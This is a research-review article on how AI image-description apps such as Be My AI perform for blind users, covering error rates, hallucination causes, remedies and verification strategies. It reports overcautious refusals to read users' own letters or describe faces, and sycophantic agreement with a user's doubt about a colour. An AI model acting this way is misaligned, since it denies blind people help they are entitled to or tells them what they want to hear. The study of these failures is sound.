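Users have little besides the app's descriptions to help them judge its answers. They heard a one-sentence description that was nearly always right, then less reliable answers in the same voice. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking the app after a run of accurate descriptions. This is a reasonable way to decide which people to trust, but the app's accurate descriptions were evidence only of how well it describes images, which is easier than answering questions about them.

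The high ratings are also weak evidence that the answers were right, because low scores mostly came from people who had found out that an answer was wrong. One man gave the lowest satisfaction score after the app misread his seat number and caused confusion as he boarded a plane. He might have given a 5 to a wrong answer about the sodium in a tin of soup if he hadn't discovered the error.

### When users judge success themselves

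People in the Be My AI diaries reported much better results. They considered 83% of the exchanges successful among the 302 where they typed or dictated follow-ups of ordinary length. The figure was still 78% among the 27 exchanges with the longest user input.

Part of the gap between 83% and VisionPal's 56.6% comes from what the studies counted. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues recorded whether people achieved their goal, so someone who got a bad answer could still succeed by taking another photograph or asking a better question. VisionPal's researchers marked each answer separately. The apps also used different prompts.

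But users can't report errors they don't notice. A few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs, which have complicated layouts and are hard to check by touch. Others caught errors, including a woman who asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad. Be My AI said February 2024, and she "knew it couldn't be that old". She would probably have recorded the answer as a success in her diary if the date had been wrong by only a week.

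The 83% figure is good evidence that people find the app useful and complete most of their tasks, but it is weak evidence about accuracy. The VisionPal count is much better evidence of that.

### Refusals over faces, letters and personal data

Models sometimes refuse to give information that is in the photograph. The argument about this began with faces, during the testing of Be My AI in 2023. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* reported that OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to become a facial recognition machine. By the time the article appeared in July, Be My AI, which ran on OpenAI's model, had stopped giving one blind tester, Jonathan Mosen, information about people's faces. Redmond wrote that arguments in blind users' Facebook groups were "at boiling point" and that some people blamed Be My Eyes for the loss.

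Be My Eyes replied in September 2023 with *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces*. The company explained that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave out facial descriptions for privacy reasons, and agreed that this was frustrating. It also distinguished identifying a person from describing a face, which the dispute had conflated. It argued that identification raises difficult legal questions, whereas description lets blind people check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs.

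A year later, GPT-4o was still inconsistent about which requests it refused. VisionPal added no restrictions of its own, so the refusals came from the model. Of the 59 abstentions, 28 concerned text and 15 concerned people or objects. The model refused several of one woman's questions about gender or eye colour, but readily described two other participants' appearance to them. It answered one request about a man's appearance because the user had misspelled it as "Discord a man there". It was just as inconsistent about reading people's letters.

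Most of the model's refusals to read text were about sensitive content, but it did not abstain when text was too unclear to read. This is nearly the opposite of what a blind user needs, since abstaining is much more useful when the model can't make out a dose than when it can easily read the user's own electricity bill.

Be My AI was sometimes more cautious. In the diaries, it avoided estimating the size of a sofa from a photograph or the depth of snow, even when the user asked it to guess the depth. It also referred people who wanted advice about medication to a professional. These refusals have a better justification, since a confident wrong number could cost someone money or cause worse harm. They can still be irritating, and one VisionPal participant said she would rather have a "best-effort" estimate with a caveat than nothing.

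To read private documents, blind people often choose between an app and another person. Sharma, Ide and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 blind and low-vision people in the United States between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT*. One had used AI to understand a mammogram report without having to ask her sister and brother-in-law. Another used it to read tax documents at night, because she didn't want to wake her family and trusted it more than a volunteer.

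Privacy was of little use when the answer was unreliable. When one participant photographed a pregnancy test, the app read it as positive several times, then as negative after more photographs. The participant was relieved, but the interview includes no independent check of which answer was right.

Other people in the same study kept sensitive material away from AI. One relied only on family or Aira agents bound by confidentiality agreements for help with medical records. Another would not submit photographs from an expensive restaurant because he was afraid that evidence of the meal could cost him his disability benefits.

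In the survey behind the American Foundation for the Blind's *Privacy Concerns*, 60% of blind and low-vision users of AI descriptions said they would choose an AI tool over a human reader for sensitive text if the tool neither saved nor shared images. Only 16% said they would if the images went to a technology company.

Refusing to read a letter doesn't address the privacy worry that the survey found. By the time a cloud-based app refuses, the photograph is already on a server, so the user has given up privacy without getting the letter read. Processing the picture on the phone, or deleting it straight away, would address the worry. A refusal might protect a third party if the letter belongs to someone else, which the model can't determine. But a sighted person holding the same letter could read it anyway, so refusing gives little protection and denies blind people help with their own letters.

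Strangers' faces are a harder case because an app that could name anyone on a bus would take away every passenger's anonymity, even if its user were blind. Descriptions without names seem much easier to defend. A participant in the study by Sharma and colleagues complained that the apps would say "two people" and leave out gender, skin tone and who was standing where. She also wanted the apps to name her friends, Jennifer and Rita. An app could describe position and appearance from the photograph alone, but to name her friends it would need either face recognition or a way for her to tell it who they are. The second option avoids most of the privacy problem.

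### How far the figures apply today

The VisionPal error rate comes from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced. The participants were all experienced, and beginners might ask vaguer questions or take worse photographs. The participants knew that researchers would see their pictures. The researchers had also told them not to rely on the app alone for critical decisions, which may have kept some of the riskiest questions out of the diaries.

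Participants chose their own tasks, so the mix of questions reflects their lives, including holiday travel. It also favours the most active participants, since three of the 20 asked more than a quarter of the questions. If every answer were independent, the margin of error around 26% would run from about 22% to 30%. The real uncertainty is wider because one person's questions tend to be similar.

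Newer models do better on visual tests. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) tests multimodal models on tasks meant to expose their weaknesses (the title doesn't refer to blind users). GPT-5 scored 42%, 71% and 65% on its three groups of tasks, while GPT-5.5 scored 56%, 85% and 84%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66%, 82% and 84%. On the same photographs and questions, a current model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did.

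It is hard to say how many fewer errors newer models make. A benchmark designed to provoke errors will exaggerate the everyday error rate, but its pictures don't have the framing and blur of photographs that blind people take. A count like VisionPal's, with a newer model and users' own questions, would settle this, but none seems to exist yet.

Fewer reading mistakes would not solve every problem either. *Lost in Instructions* (2026) followed blind people as they tried to assemble, operate and troubleshoot products, using manuals together with tools such as Be My AI and ChatGPT. None of them completed a task independently, and they got fewer than half of the steps right. Hallucinations were one cause, and another was that the rewritten instructions still assumed the reader could see. For example, a model can correctly read out "line up the red arrows", but a blind user still won't know where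 the arrows are.

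## Why models describe things that are not there

Blind listeners may notice some kinds of hallucination much sooner than others. If a description invents a mug beside the kettle, the listener may discover the error at once by reaching for the mug and touching bare worktop. The listener may never discover that a person described at the far end of a waiting room was invented.

Wrong attributes are harder to catch, since a blind person can't check a colour by touch. In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models, partly on videos that blind people had recorded. In one example, a model called a pair of pink sandals blue.

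If a description places the keys to the left of the laptop when they are on the right, the user usually just has to feel around for a few seconds. A wrong position is more serious when the user has asked which of two doors is the way out.

Blind people can sometimes detect misread text by holding the object. Garg and colleagues mention a model describing a 12-ounce drinks can as a 12-pack, an error that would be obvious to anyone holding the can. But the open model Molmo read "organics" on a carton of O Organics almond milk and named a different brand, Horizon Organic, whose carton may well feel the same.

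Models also mistake what an object is for. Karamolegkou and colleagues give the example of a liquid level indicator, which hangs on the rim of a cup and beeps when the cup is nearly full. A model called it a measuring cup. Someone who didn't already know what the device was might believe that description.

### Expectations that outweigh the picture

In the kitchen sink example, the language prior biased the description towards a drying rack. Measuring this bias requires pictures in which the usual answer is wrong. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) generated 554 pairs of realistic images that differed in a single count, such as a normal rabbit and the same rabbit with four ears. They checked every pair by hand and asked models how many ears, legs or wheels there were.

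People who saw each image for a few seconds were right on 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Of all the models' answers to the altered images, 39.1% were the usual number and only 11.4% were some other wrong number. If the models were just bad at counting, their wrong answers would have been spread over many numbers.

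The models made more mistakes when parts were missing than when parts were added. They gave the usual number of parts for 64% to 67% of the pictures with something removed, and for 22% to 36% of those with something added. They are therefore more likely to miss that a broken chair has three legs than that a rabbit has four ears, and the broken chair is also more likely to be found in a home.

"Language prior" is a slightly narrow name for this. When the researchers replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, the results barely changed, so recognising the parrot in the picture must have been enough to make the model give the usual number. Words can still add to the effect. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), putting "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before a question about an altered animal lowered accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%.

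*Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) tracked which answer an open model favoured at each layer. The answer expected from prior knowledge tended to appear first, and evidence from the image overrode it only in later layers, if at all.

Strange animals are rare, so the usual answer is mostly right in ordinary life, which is partly why the models did so well on the normal images. But people often photograph a thing because something about it seems off, and the usual answer is least useful in those cases.

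### Detail that never reaches the model

Current services keep far more of a photograph's detail than LLaVA-1.5 did, but many still shrink large pictures. For example, a phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels reaches Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 2,212 by 1,659.

*Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested how well seven models could read small text after a service shrinks an image. Each image showed five random letters and digits on a small white label, and a red ring around the label made it easy to find. Because the characters were random, the models could not use language patterns to guess them. The test used the same text sizes on small and large grey backgrounds, and the larger the background, the more a service had to shrink the image.

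Sonnet 5.5 needed capitals 4.2 pixels tall to read half the codes on an image 1,024 pixels wide, 6.5 pixels tall at a width of 4,096, and 12.0 pixels tall at 8,000. Gemini 3.8 Flash needed 4.2, 7.5 and 13.2 pixels at the same widths.

These numbers translate roughly into distances. In a photograph 4,000 pixels wide that covers 30 cm of table, small print with capitals 1.5 mm tall has capitals about 20 pixels tall, which is plenty. If the photograph covers a metre, the capitals are 6 pixels tall, and both models would probably fail. This assumes crisp black print on white and an app that sends the photograph at full size, so real results will often be worse.

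In the same study, Vohra and Xu then asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs. They cut each photograph into up to nine overlapping tiles and sent these with an overview. This raised Sonnet 5.5's accuracy by 17.2 percentage points on photographs that the service would otherwise have shrunk, and by 5.3 points on those that already arrived at full size. Shrinking therefore explains much of the missed detail but not all of it. Vohra and Xu think tiles also help because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photograph.

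### Errors that build on earlier words

In long descriptions, hallucinations cluster towards the end. The obvious explanation is that uncertainty accumulates with every word. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, using 500 web photographs and three open models that are now old, including LLaVA-1.5.

In one run, the researchers cropped the photographs to about a third of their area. In another, they put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the answer, which the answer's length alone can't explain. The researchers propose that the model runs out of things it can recognise while the prompt still requires a full description, so it continues with things that would fit the scene.

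They also used five different prompts to get descriptions of each picture. About 70% of the hallucinated objects appeared in more than one of the five answers, so a second description may well repeat hallucinations from the first.

The text a model has already written also draws its attention away from the picture. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next word. *Visual Attention Never Fades* (2025) measured it across 3,000 LLaVA-1.5 captions and found that as a caption grew, the share going to the image fell sharply and the share going to text rose.

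Follow-up questions can make this worse. For *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 4,992 six-turn conversations about real photographs. The third turn introduced a false detail, such as a leopard where the photograph showed a cheetah. Accuracy collapsed over the third to fifth turns, then recovered considerably when the sixth told the model to look closely at the image again. The models still had the visual information, but they had given more weight to the conversation. These conversations were deliberately misleading, but a blind user who believed a wrong first description could ask the same sort of question in good faith.

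### Training that rewards an answer

During training, a model receives a penalty that depends on how improbable it made the correct answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show how little this penalty may do to make a model use the picture. Let $V$ be the image, $Q$ the question and $A$ the answer. Compare the best model that ignores the image with the best model that uses it. The difference in their average penalty is

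$$I(A;V\mid Q)=H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty about the answer. The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known.

Suppose 95% of the bananas in the training data are yellow, the rest are green, and the image always shows which. The image then adds only 0.29 bits of information about the answer to "What colour is the banana?", so a model can ignore it with little increase in its training loss. If shirts come in four equally common colours, the image adds 2 bits for the same question about a shirt.

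Ordinary training data also contain hardly any questions with a missing or irrelevant photograph, so models don't learn how to handle them. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on visual questions in 20 categories with the images removed. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models confidently made up visual details, including number plates and expiry dates, more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in model testing, most models did this 90% to 100% of the time.

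For someone using a phone, the nearest equivalent is a photograph that fails to upload. An app can easily check for a missing file, but that check would not catch a black frame from a covered lens, because the app still receives a photograph.

### Questions that take something for granted

The question "What colour is the bicycle?" assumes that there is a bicycle. A sighted person usually knows whether there is one before asking, but a blind person may be relying on memory or an earlier answer.

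*Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) compared several ways of training the same open model, Qwen3.5-9B. Three versions learned from questions about objects that were always in the picture, and another learned by describing what was visible. When asked about a bicycle in a photograph of a scooter, the question-trained versions gave details of the bicycle, while the description-trained version identified the scooter and rejected the question. The comparison isolates the effect of training well, but it uses individual examples, so it doesn't show how often each version makes mistakes.

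*PVFH-Bench* (2026) measures a similar problem with false-premise questions, such as whether an absent object is to the left or right of a real one. An answer counts as correct only if it rejects the premise or declines to answer. Qwen3-VL models scored 81% to 88% on the plain false-premise questions and 58% on the harder set that gives the benchmark its name.

### What CHAIR and POPE measure

Most research on hallucination uses two measures, both usually run on COCO, a collection of web photographs with lists of the objects in them. CHAIR scores free descriptions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) gives its two formulas:

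$$\text{CHAIR}_I=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}\qquad \text{CHAIR}_S=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose the photograph of the sink contains a sink, a cup, forks and spoons. One model's caption mentions a sink, a cup, forks and a knife, but there is no knife in the photograph. Another model's caption mentions only a sink and a cup. The two captions contain six object mentions in total, one of them hallucinated, so $\text{CHAIR}_I$ is 1/6, or about 17%. One of the two captions contains a hallucination, so $\text{CHAIR}_S$ is 50%.

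A caption that said only "a sink" would get a perfect score, though it wouldn't help the man who owns the dishes, so *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) also reports caption length and how many of the real objects the captions mention. The score ignores wrong colours, positions and readings. COCO labels only 80 kinds of object, including cups and forks but not doors, stairs or medicine boxes. The scoring also matches words without regard to context, and *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) had to filter out "orange" because the colour was being counted as the fruit.

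POPE tests models with yes-or-no questions instead. For the same photograph, the questions might cover three objects that are present (sink, cup, fork) and three that are absent (knife, bottle, banana). A model that answers no only for the bottle and banana has an accuracy of 5/6, or 83%. Its recall is 100%, because it said yes to all three objects present. Its precision is 75%, because one of its four yeses, the knife, was wrong. Reporting precision alongside recall exposes a model that says yes to everything, which would have 100% recall but only 50% precision.

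But POPE's questions name the object, so they can't show whether the model would have added a knife to its description of the sink unprompted. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) points out that judging whether an object exists is a different task from noticing that a question wrongly assumes it does. A model could answer "no" to POPE's question "Is there a knife?" and still describe the knife's handle when asked its colour.

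### Photographs taken by blind people

Neither measure deals with a photograph too poor to answer from, but some of the VizWiz questions do.

*Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small open models on 512 VizWiz questions, 166 of them officially unanswerable. With an ordinary prompt, the five models with detailed results declined to answer only 11% to 25% of the unanswerable questions. When they declined, they were right 86% to 96% of the time. VisionPal's users encountered the same tendency to answer unanswerable questions in daily life.

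The same models also had to name dishes in Food-101, a collection of food photographs from the web. Each of the five abstained on less than 1% of the dishes that it had repeatedly failed to identify. The models therefore abstained somewhat more often when the photograph was bad than when they could not identify the dish, but in both cases they nearly always answered.

Karamolegkou and colleagues tested nine open models on VizWiz questions and found accuracy from 40.2% to 75.6%. The two best had seen VizWiz questions during training, which raised their scores. When the researchers translated 500 questions into 34 other languages, the top model, PaliGemma, fell to 16.9%, and no model scored above 45%. Models often answered in English regardless of the question's language. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) quotes Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers,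 as saying that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers".

These results don't cleanly compare blind people's photographs with web images, because the questions differ too. The product test by Garg and colleagues comes closer. GPT-4.1 identified nearly every product in faultless photographs taken by blind people and did much worse only on faulty ones. At least for American groceries, the difficulty seems to come from blur and framing rather than from anything unusual about what blind people photograph.

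### What the remedies gain and cost

A well-known remedy, visual contrastive decoding, changes how the software picks each word. It runs the model on the real photograph and again on a version covered in random noise. Words that stay likely when the picture is unreadable probably come from the prior, so the method marks them down:

$$\text{score}=(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{photo}}-\alpha\log p_{\text{noise}}$$

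Suppose the model gives "rack" a probability of 0.5 and "cup" 0.4 with the real photograph of the sink, but gives "rack" 0.6 and "cup" 0.1 with the noisy one. Ordinary decoding picks "rack". With $\alpha=1$, ranking by the score is the same as ranking by $p_{\text{photo}}^2/p_{\text{noise}}$, which is 0.42 for "rack" and 1.6 for "cup", so the method picks "cup".

An unreadable picture also makes "I can't tell" more likely, so the subtraction penalizes that response too. Zhang and colleagues tested this method for reducing hallucination on VizWiz's questions about blind people's photographs. One LLaVA model's abstentions on the unanswerable questions fell from 25% to 6%, and all five models with detailed results scored lower on their answers than with ordinary decoding.

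Their own version tells the model that it may abstain and keeps the effect of that instruction out of the subtraction. Converted from percentages into numbers of questions, the results for Qwen3-VL were:

| Method | Abstained on unanswerable (of 166) | Abstained on answerable (of 346) | Answer score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 27 | 1 | 37.5 |
| Contrastive decoding | 25 | 1 | 35.4 |
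| Zhang and colleagues' version | 117 | 58 | 27.2 |

The new version adds 90 justified abstentions and 57 needless ones. That is worthwhile when someone asks about the dose on a medicine box, since a needless abstention means taking another photograph and a wrong answer could be much worse. For a question about the colour of a mug, the extra abstentions would mostly be a nuisance.

Developers can also add the missing training examples, in which the image does not support an answer. Ahmed and colleagues first trained models to match questions with the right images. They then showed the models each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind, and trained them to decline to answer in the last three cases. Across 15 training runs on 10 base models, the models gave unsupported answers for 3% to 18% of blank or wrong images, down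 from 45% to 88%.

Training on general examples of refusal didn't have this effect, which supports the idea that the gap in the training data was the cause. The training that did work also made models decline some valid questions. For one model, the rate varied from 3.5% to 25% between runs that differed only in their random starting point. The training images also didn't include blind users' most typical problem, a blurred or badly framed photograph of the right object.

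Chen and colleagues, who built the sunglasses camera, used a method that needs fewer resources. Their system adds the names of objects found by a separate recognition model to the prompt. It described scenes more accurately than the same language model alone, but it depends on the recognition model being right.

Shorter descriptions also reduce hallucination, but they leave more out. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites evidence that remedies tested on CHAIR often gain precision by mentioning fewer of the real objects. However, *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) reports fewer hallucinations with about the same share of real objects mentioned on AMBER, a benchmark that measures both.

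Warning the model helps a little. When Alzahrani and colleagues told models that some images were altered and that they should count only what was visible, average accuracy on the altered images rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. Letting four models reason before answering added 3.8 points on average.

### How the newest models score

Recent results for commercial models come mainly from tests other than CHAIR and POPE. Vohra and Xu, for example, tested three mid-tier models from 2026 on 601 questions about small objects. Every question included the option to answer that the image did not show enough detail.

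| Model | Correct, photograph sent whole | Correct, best zooming method | Confidently wrong when the detail was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 83.0% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7% | 83.7% | – |

GPT-6.1 Sol's first figure is low mostly because OpenAI's service rejected very large images. The model scored 79.0% on the photographs the service accepted, and an ordinary 12-megapixel phone picture is well within the size limit. Zooming requires extra processing. Using nine tiles requires the most, while letting the model choose a region and then view it enlarged takes about 40% as much image data.

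The last column covers questions that a model got right from tiles but wrong from the whole photograph, where the detail had probably been lost. Sonnet and Gemini each said they couldn't tell in about half of these cases. For their other wrong answers, Sonnet usually stated low confidence, while Gemini always stated high confidence.

Newer models are also biased toward what images usually show. In the counting test, Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score of the 16 models on normal images, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered images right. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on the altered images, at 64.6% and 62.1%.

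Models almost never claimed to have read the random codes when the text was far too small. Vohra and Xu think Gemini's confident errors on the photographs came largely from the multiple-choice format, which always includes a plausible guess. A user who asks whether the tablets are 100 mg or 200 mg also gives the model plausible guesses.

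## Checking a description without sight

A blind person has to judge a description from its words and from whatever else they know or can feel, whereas a sighted person who doubts it can look at the picture. The voice reading it aloud sounds the same whether the description is right or wrong.

*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) summarises earlier research on when blind people decide to check a description. The decision depends on the stakes, whether a check is possible, and how believable the description sounds. Believability is a poor guide with language models because the language prior makes many of their wrong answers sound plausible.

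### How many errors people catch

The most quoted figure, that blind people catch about half of the errors, comes from *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024), which studied a small object recogniser, not a language model. The app could give one of 15 product names or "Don't know". Twelve blind and low-vision people used it at home, going through the 15 products twice. For each product, they took a photograph, heard a name, and judged whether it was right and how sure they were.

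The app gave the right name 76% of the time. On average, participants caught 49% of the wrong names. When they accepted a wrong name, they were certain or very certain in 84% of cases. Practice made no clear difference, as participants caught 51% of the wrong names in the first round and 46% in the second.

Checking helped a little. Participants rarely rejected a correct name, and about 86% of the names they accepted were right, ten percentage points more than with the app alone.

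The products included pairs that feel the same, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, which made errors harder to catch than they would be in most kitchens. But the test was easier in other ways, because participants knew to expect errors, held the product in their hands, and had heard the list of 15 possibilities. Someone listening to a description of a photograph from a friend has none of these advantages, so the figure of one half may well be too high for that situation.

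Eight of the 12 participants nevertheless disagreed that errors were hard to identify. The researchers also asked participants about the apps they already used. In nine of the 20 person-app pairs, the person never checked the output. One man explained, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it".

Some people believe a description even when it doesn't fit the text that accompanies the picture. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, showed six blind Twitter users 14 tweets with automatic captions and warned them that some captions would be wrong. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton promised to disprove people who say "our best days are behind us". The caption described a man doing a skateboard trick, but the picture showed Clinton walking on to a stage. One woman made sense of this by imagining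 that the skateboarder was old. She had just told the researchers that she always asked her daughter to look at pictures before sharing them, but she said she would probably have shared this one.

That captioner was much worse than current models. But a language model's errors are usually more plausible in context than a skateboarder in a campaign tweet, so the listener has even less reason to doubt them.

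People may also blame themselves when an answer is wrong. One of the six people interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributed failures to bad lighting or distance, calling it "garbage in, garbage out". This explanation is often correct, as the product test by Garg and colleagues showed, but GPT-4o also misread text in VisionPal photographs that researchers could read. A user who always blames the photograph will keep retaking it and may never find out which tasks the model is bad at.

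### Touch, sound, smell and prior knowledge

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind and low-vision people in September and October 2023 about how they check the information apps give them. Only seven were using Be My AI at the time, so most of the errors they described came from older software. The same checks apply to language models.

Blind people can often check what an object is by touching it. An app described one participant's shopping as "possibly ice pop or possibly ice cream bar", but the participant could feel three corn cobs through the cellophane. Touch can also help with colour if the person already knows which colour goes with which material. Another participant was told that a shirt was light blue but recognised it by its material as the lavender one.

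Sound and smell work similarly. One person shakes cans to tell beans from tomatoes. The products in Hong and Kacorri's study included dill and oregano, which most cooks could tell apart by smell once the jars were open. None of these senses can check printed information such as a dose or an expiry date, and they don't help with a picture on a screen or a sign across the road.

Blind people can use prior knowledge to catch implausible answers. A participant in the study by Alharbi and colleagues used Be My AI in a familiar bar and noticed that it listed brands the bar didn't sell. Several participants automatically correct common reading errors, such as a web address that ends in "dot corn" instead of "dot com".

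A plausible error can go unnoticed. Seeing AI gave one participant October 1st as the deadline for some paperwork. The date on the form was "10/01", meaning 10 January, but the spoken date didn't sound wrong. Prior knowledge can also make people doubt a correct answer. Another participant heard that there was a vending machine in a school staff room and doubted it because they had never come across one in a staff room before. A colleague confirmed that it was there.

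Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people and found the same limit. One participant had caught a wrong measurement only because they already knew something about the subject. Prior knowledge is least useful as a check when people most need one, because they have little reason to ask about what they already know.

Sometimes a user can test an answer by acting on it. One participant asked Be My AI for the extension number of their office phone, dialled it, and reached the school counsellor, so they knew within seconds that the number was wrong. This check works well when acting on a wrong answer would do no harm, which excludes questions about medicine.

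### Asking again or asking someone else

One person Sakib and colleagues interviewed checks descriptions by taking three or four pictures from different angles: "If it says 'bottle' three times, then I believe it." A new photograph can remove glare, bring a missing word into view or show another side of the packet. It helps less with errors that come from patterns the model learned in training, because the same patterns influence its description of every picture.

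Another participant liked to challenge the app. When they asked whether it was sure a shirt was red, the app apologised and replied that on a closer look the shirt was maroon. The participant found this reassuring, but the correction is weak evidence of the shirt's colour. Models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user against the evidence, so the app could have given the same reply about a bright red shirt. Asking "What colour is this shirt?" in a new conversation is a better test, because the input then contains neither the first answer nor the user's doubt.

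Models don't always change a wrong answer when a user questions it. In the study by Alharbi and colleagues, Be My AI described a white cane in a photograph as a "hiking pole", and kept calling it that after a participant asked whether it was really a white cane.

A second app can expose an error that only one model makes, but the user may still not know what is there. When Seeing AI and TapTapSee, an object-recognition app, described the same room, one mentioned a clock and the other a hat, and the user wondered whether it was either. The second app also has to be able to do the task. Someone who suspected that Be My AI had listed a grill's buttons in the wrong order couldn't check with Seeing AI, because the buttons were labeled with symbols instead of words.

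Barcodes are a better cross-check for groceries. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants scans the barcode first and then checks whether the description matches. The scanner looks up a number in a database, so it should not make the same mistakes as a model that interprets a picture. But the lookup doesn't give the expiry date, and it works only if the product is in the database. A shopper at a Mexican grocery described spending six minutes finding a barcode that Seeing AI then didn't recognise.

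A sighted person can catch almost any visible error, and can also say "I'm not sure" or pick up a packet and look again. Some blind participants ask casually when somebody is around. One checks the colour of a shirt with the driver who picks them up. Others ask for help only with bills and medical papers. Sighted people also make mistakes, like the colour-blind volunteer who misdescribed a tie, and asking them takes time and means giving up some privacy.

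### Showing where descriptions differ

Software can do some of this comparing, for example by letting people explore a picture in pieces. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites ImageExplorer, a system that blind participants used to explore images by touch. They became more sceptical of AI errors than when they read captions.

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) automated the check with a second app in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. Their system sent a picture and a question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro three times each, producing nine descriptions. Repeating the same request can produce different answers because the software picks each word partly at random.

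Rewording the question can also change the answer. When asked whether some clothes matched, Gemini answered that they didn't really, but when asked whether they went well together, it called them "a fairly standard casual combination". The experiment used fixed wording to avoid confusing participants with such differences.

The system could present the nine descriptions in three styles:

- A list gave all nine in full.
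- A variation-aware description merged them into one text and joined conflicting details with "or", as in a coffee table with "a marble or glass or wood top". Users could choose to hear how many descriptions supported each version.
- A variation summary listed what the models agreed on, where they disagreed, and what only one of them had mentioned.

To produce the merged text, another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, split the descriptions into single facts, grouped the facts about the same thing, and condensed the result into the summary.

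Fifteen blind and low-vision people tried the system on nine difficult pictures, including a blurred medicine bottle, a washing-machine panel and a chart of alcohol references in Taylor Swift's songs. For each picture, they had up to four minutes to point out claims that seemed wrong, speculative or a matter of opinion. Each person judged three pictures using a single description, three using the list, and three using the merged description and summary together.

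| | Single description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Wrong or speculative claims correctly flagged, total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims flagged by mistake, total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the merged description and summary as with a single description. False alarms rose from 5 to 13, but correct flags rose by a larger factor, so a flag was more likely to be right. Some false alarms came from details that only a few descriptions mentioned. One participant distrusted a correct figure for Romania on a map because some of the models had left it out.

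The 4.9 doesn't mean that people caught 4.9 times the share of errors, because nine descriptions contain more wrong claims than one. The researchers had also chosen pictures that were likely to make models disagree. Lower trust was appropriate for those, but calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the answer is, so it should stay high for an easy photograph with a good description. The experiment had no such photographs, so it couldn't test this.

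Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred variations to a single description, and 11 ranked the summary first. When they could try their own pictures, most chose something with real consequences, such as a medicine dose or a map of an approaching tornado's path. One pointed out that variations also work well with touch. If one model describes a medicine bottle as square and another describes it as round, the person holding it knows which model to doubt.

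Checking descriptions this way takes time. The study didn't measure listening time, but 13 of the 15 participants said the list was too much to process, since a screen reader goes through it from top to bottom and the user has to remember every earlier version. If each description had 100 words, all nine would take between five and six minutes at an ordinary speaking rate, longer than the time allowed. The summary is much quicker, although some participants found the merged description overwhelming too. The system also has to run nine queries before it can start comparing the answers.

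### What agreement is worth

Suppose that three models each answer a question wrongly 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is

$$0.2\times0.2\times0.2=0.008$$

or 0.8%. If the same photographs defeat all three, the chance is 20%, and the second and third answers have added nothing.

What a user needs to know is how often a unanimous answer is wrong. For a question with two possible answers, such as whether the tablets are 100 mg or 200 mg, it works out like this:

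| How the errors overlap | All three wrong | All three agree | Wrong when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 52.0% | 1.5% |
| Half shared | 10.1% | 73.3% | 13.8% |
| Fully shared | 20.0% | 100% | 20.0% |

In the middle row, all three models get the same tenth of the questions wrong, and each independently gets 11.1% of the rest wrong, so each model's error rate is still 20%. Even with this partial overlap, a unanimous answer is wrong almost 14% of the time, which is not much better than asking one model.

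Real models share at least some errors. In the product test by Garg and colleagues, three of the four models called the Sprite Zero carton Pepsi, so a majority vote would have been wrong. When models miscounted the legs or ears in altered pictures, more than three-quarters of their wrong answers were the usual number, so two models that both fail will often give the same wrong answer. Asking one model repeatedly is probably worse, because the models Zheng and colleagues tested often invented the same objects again in another description.

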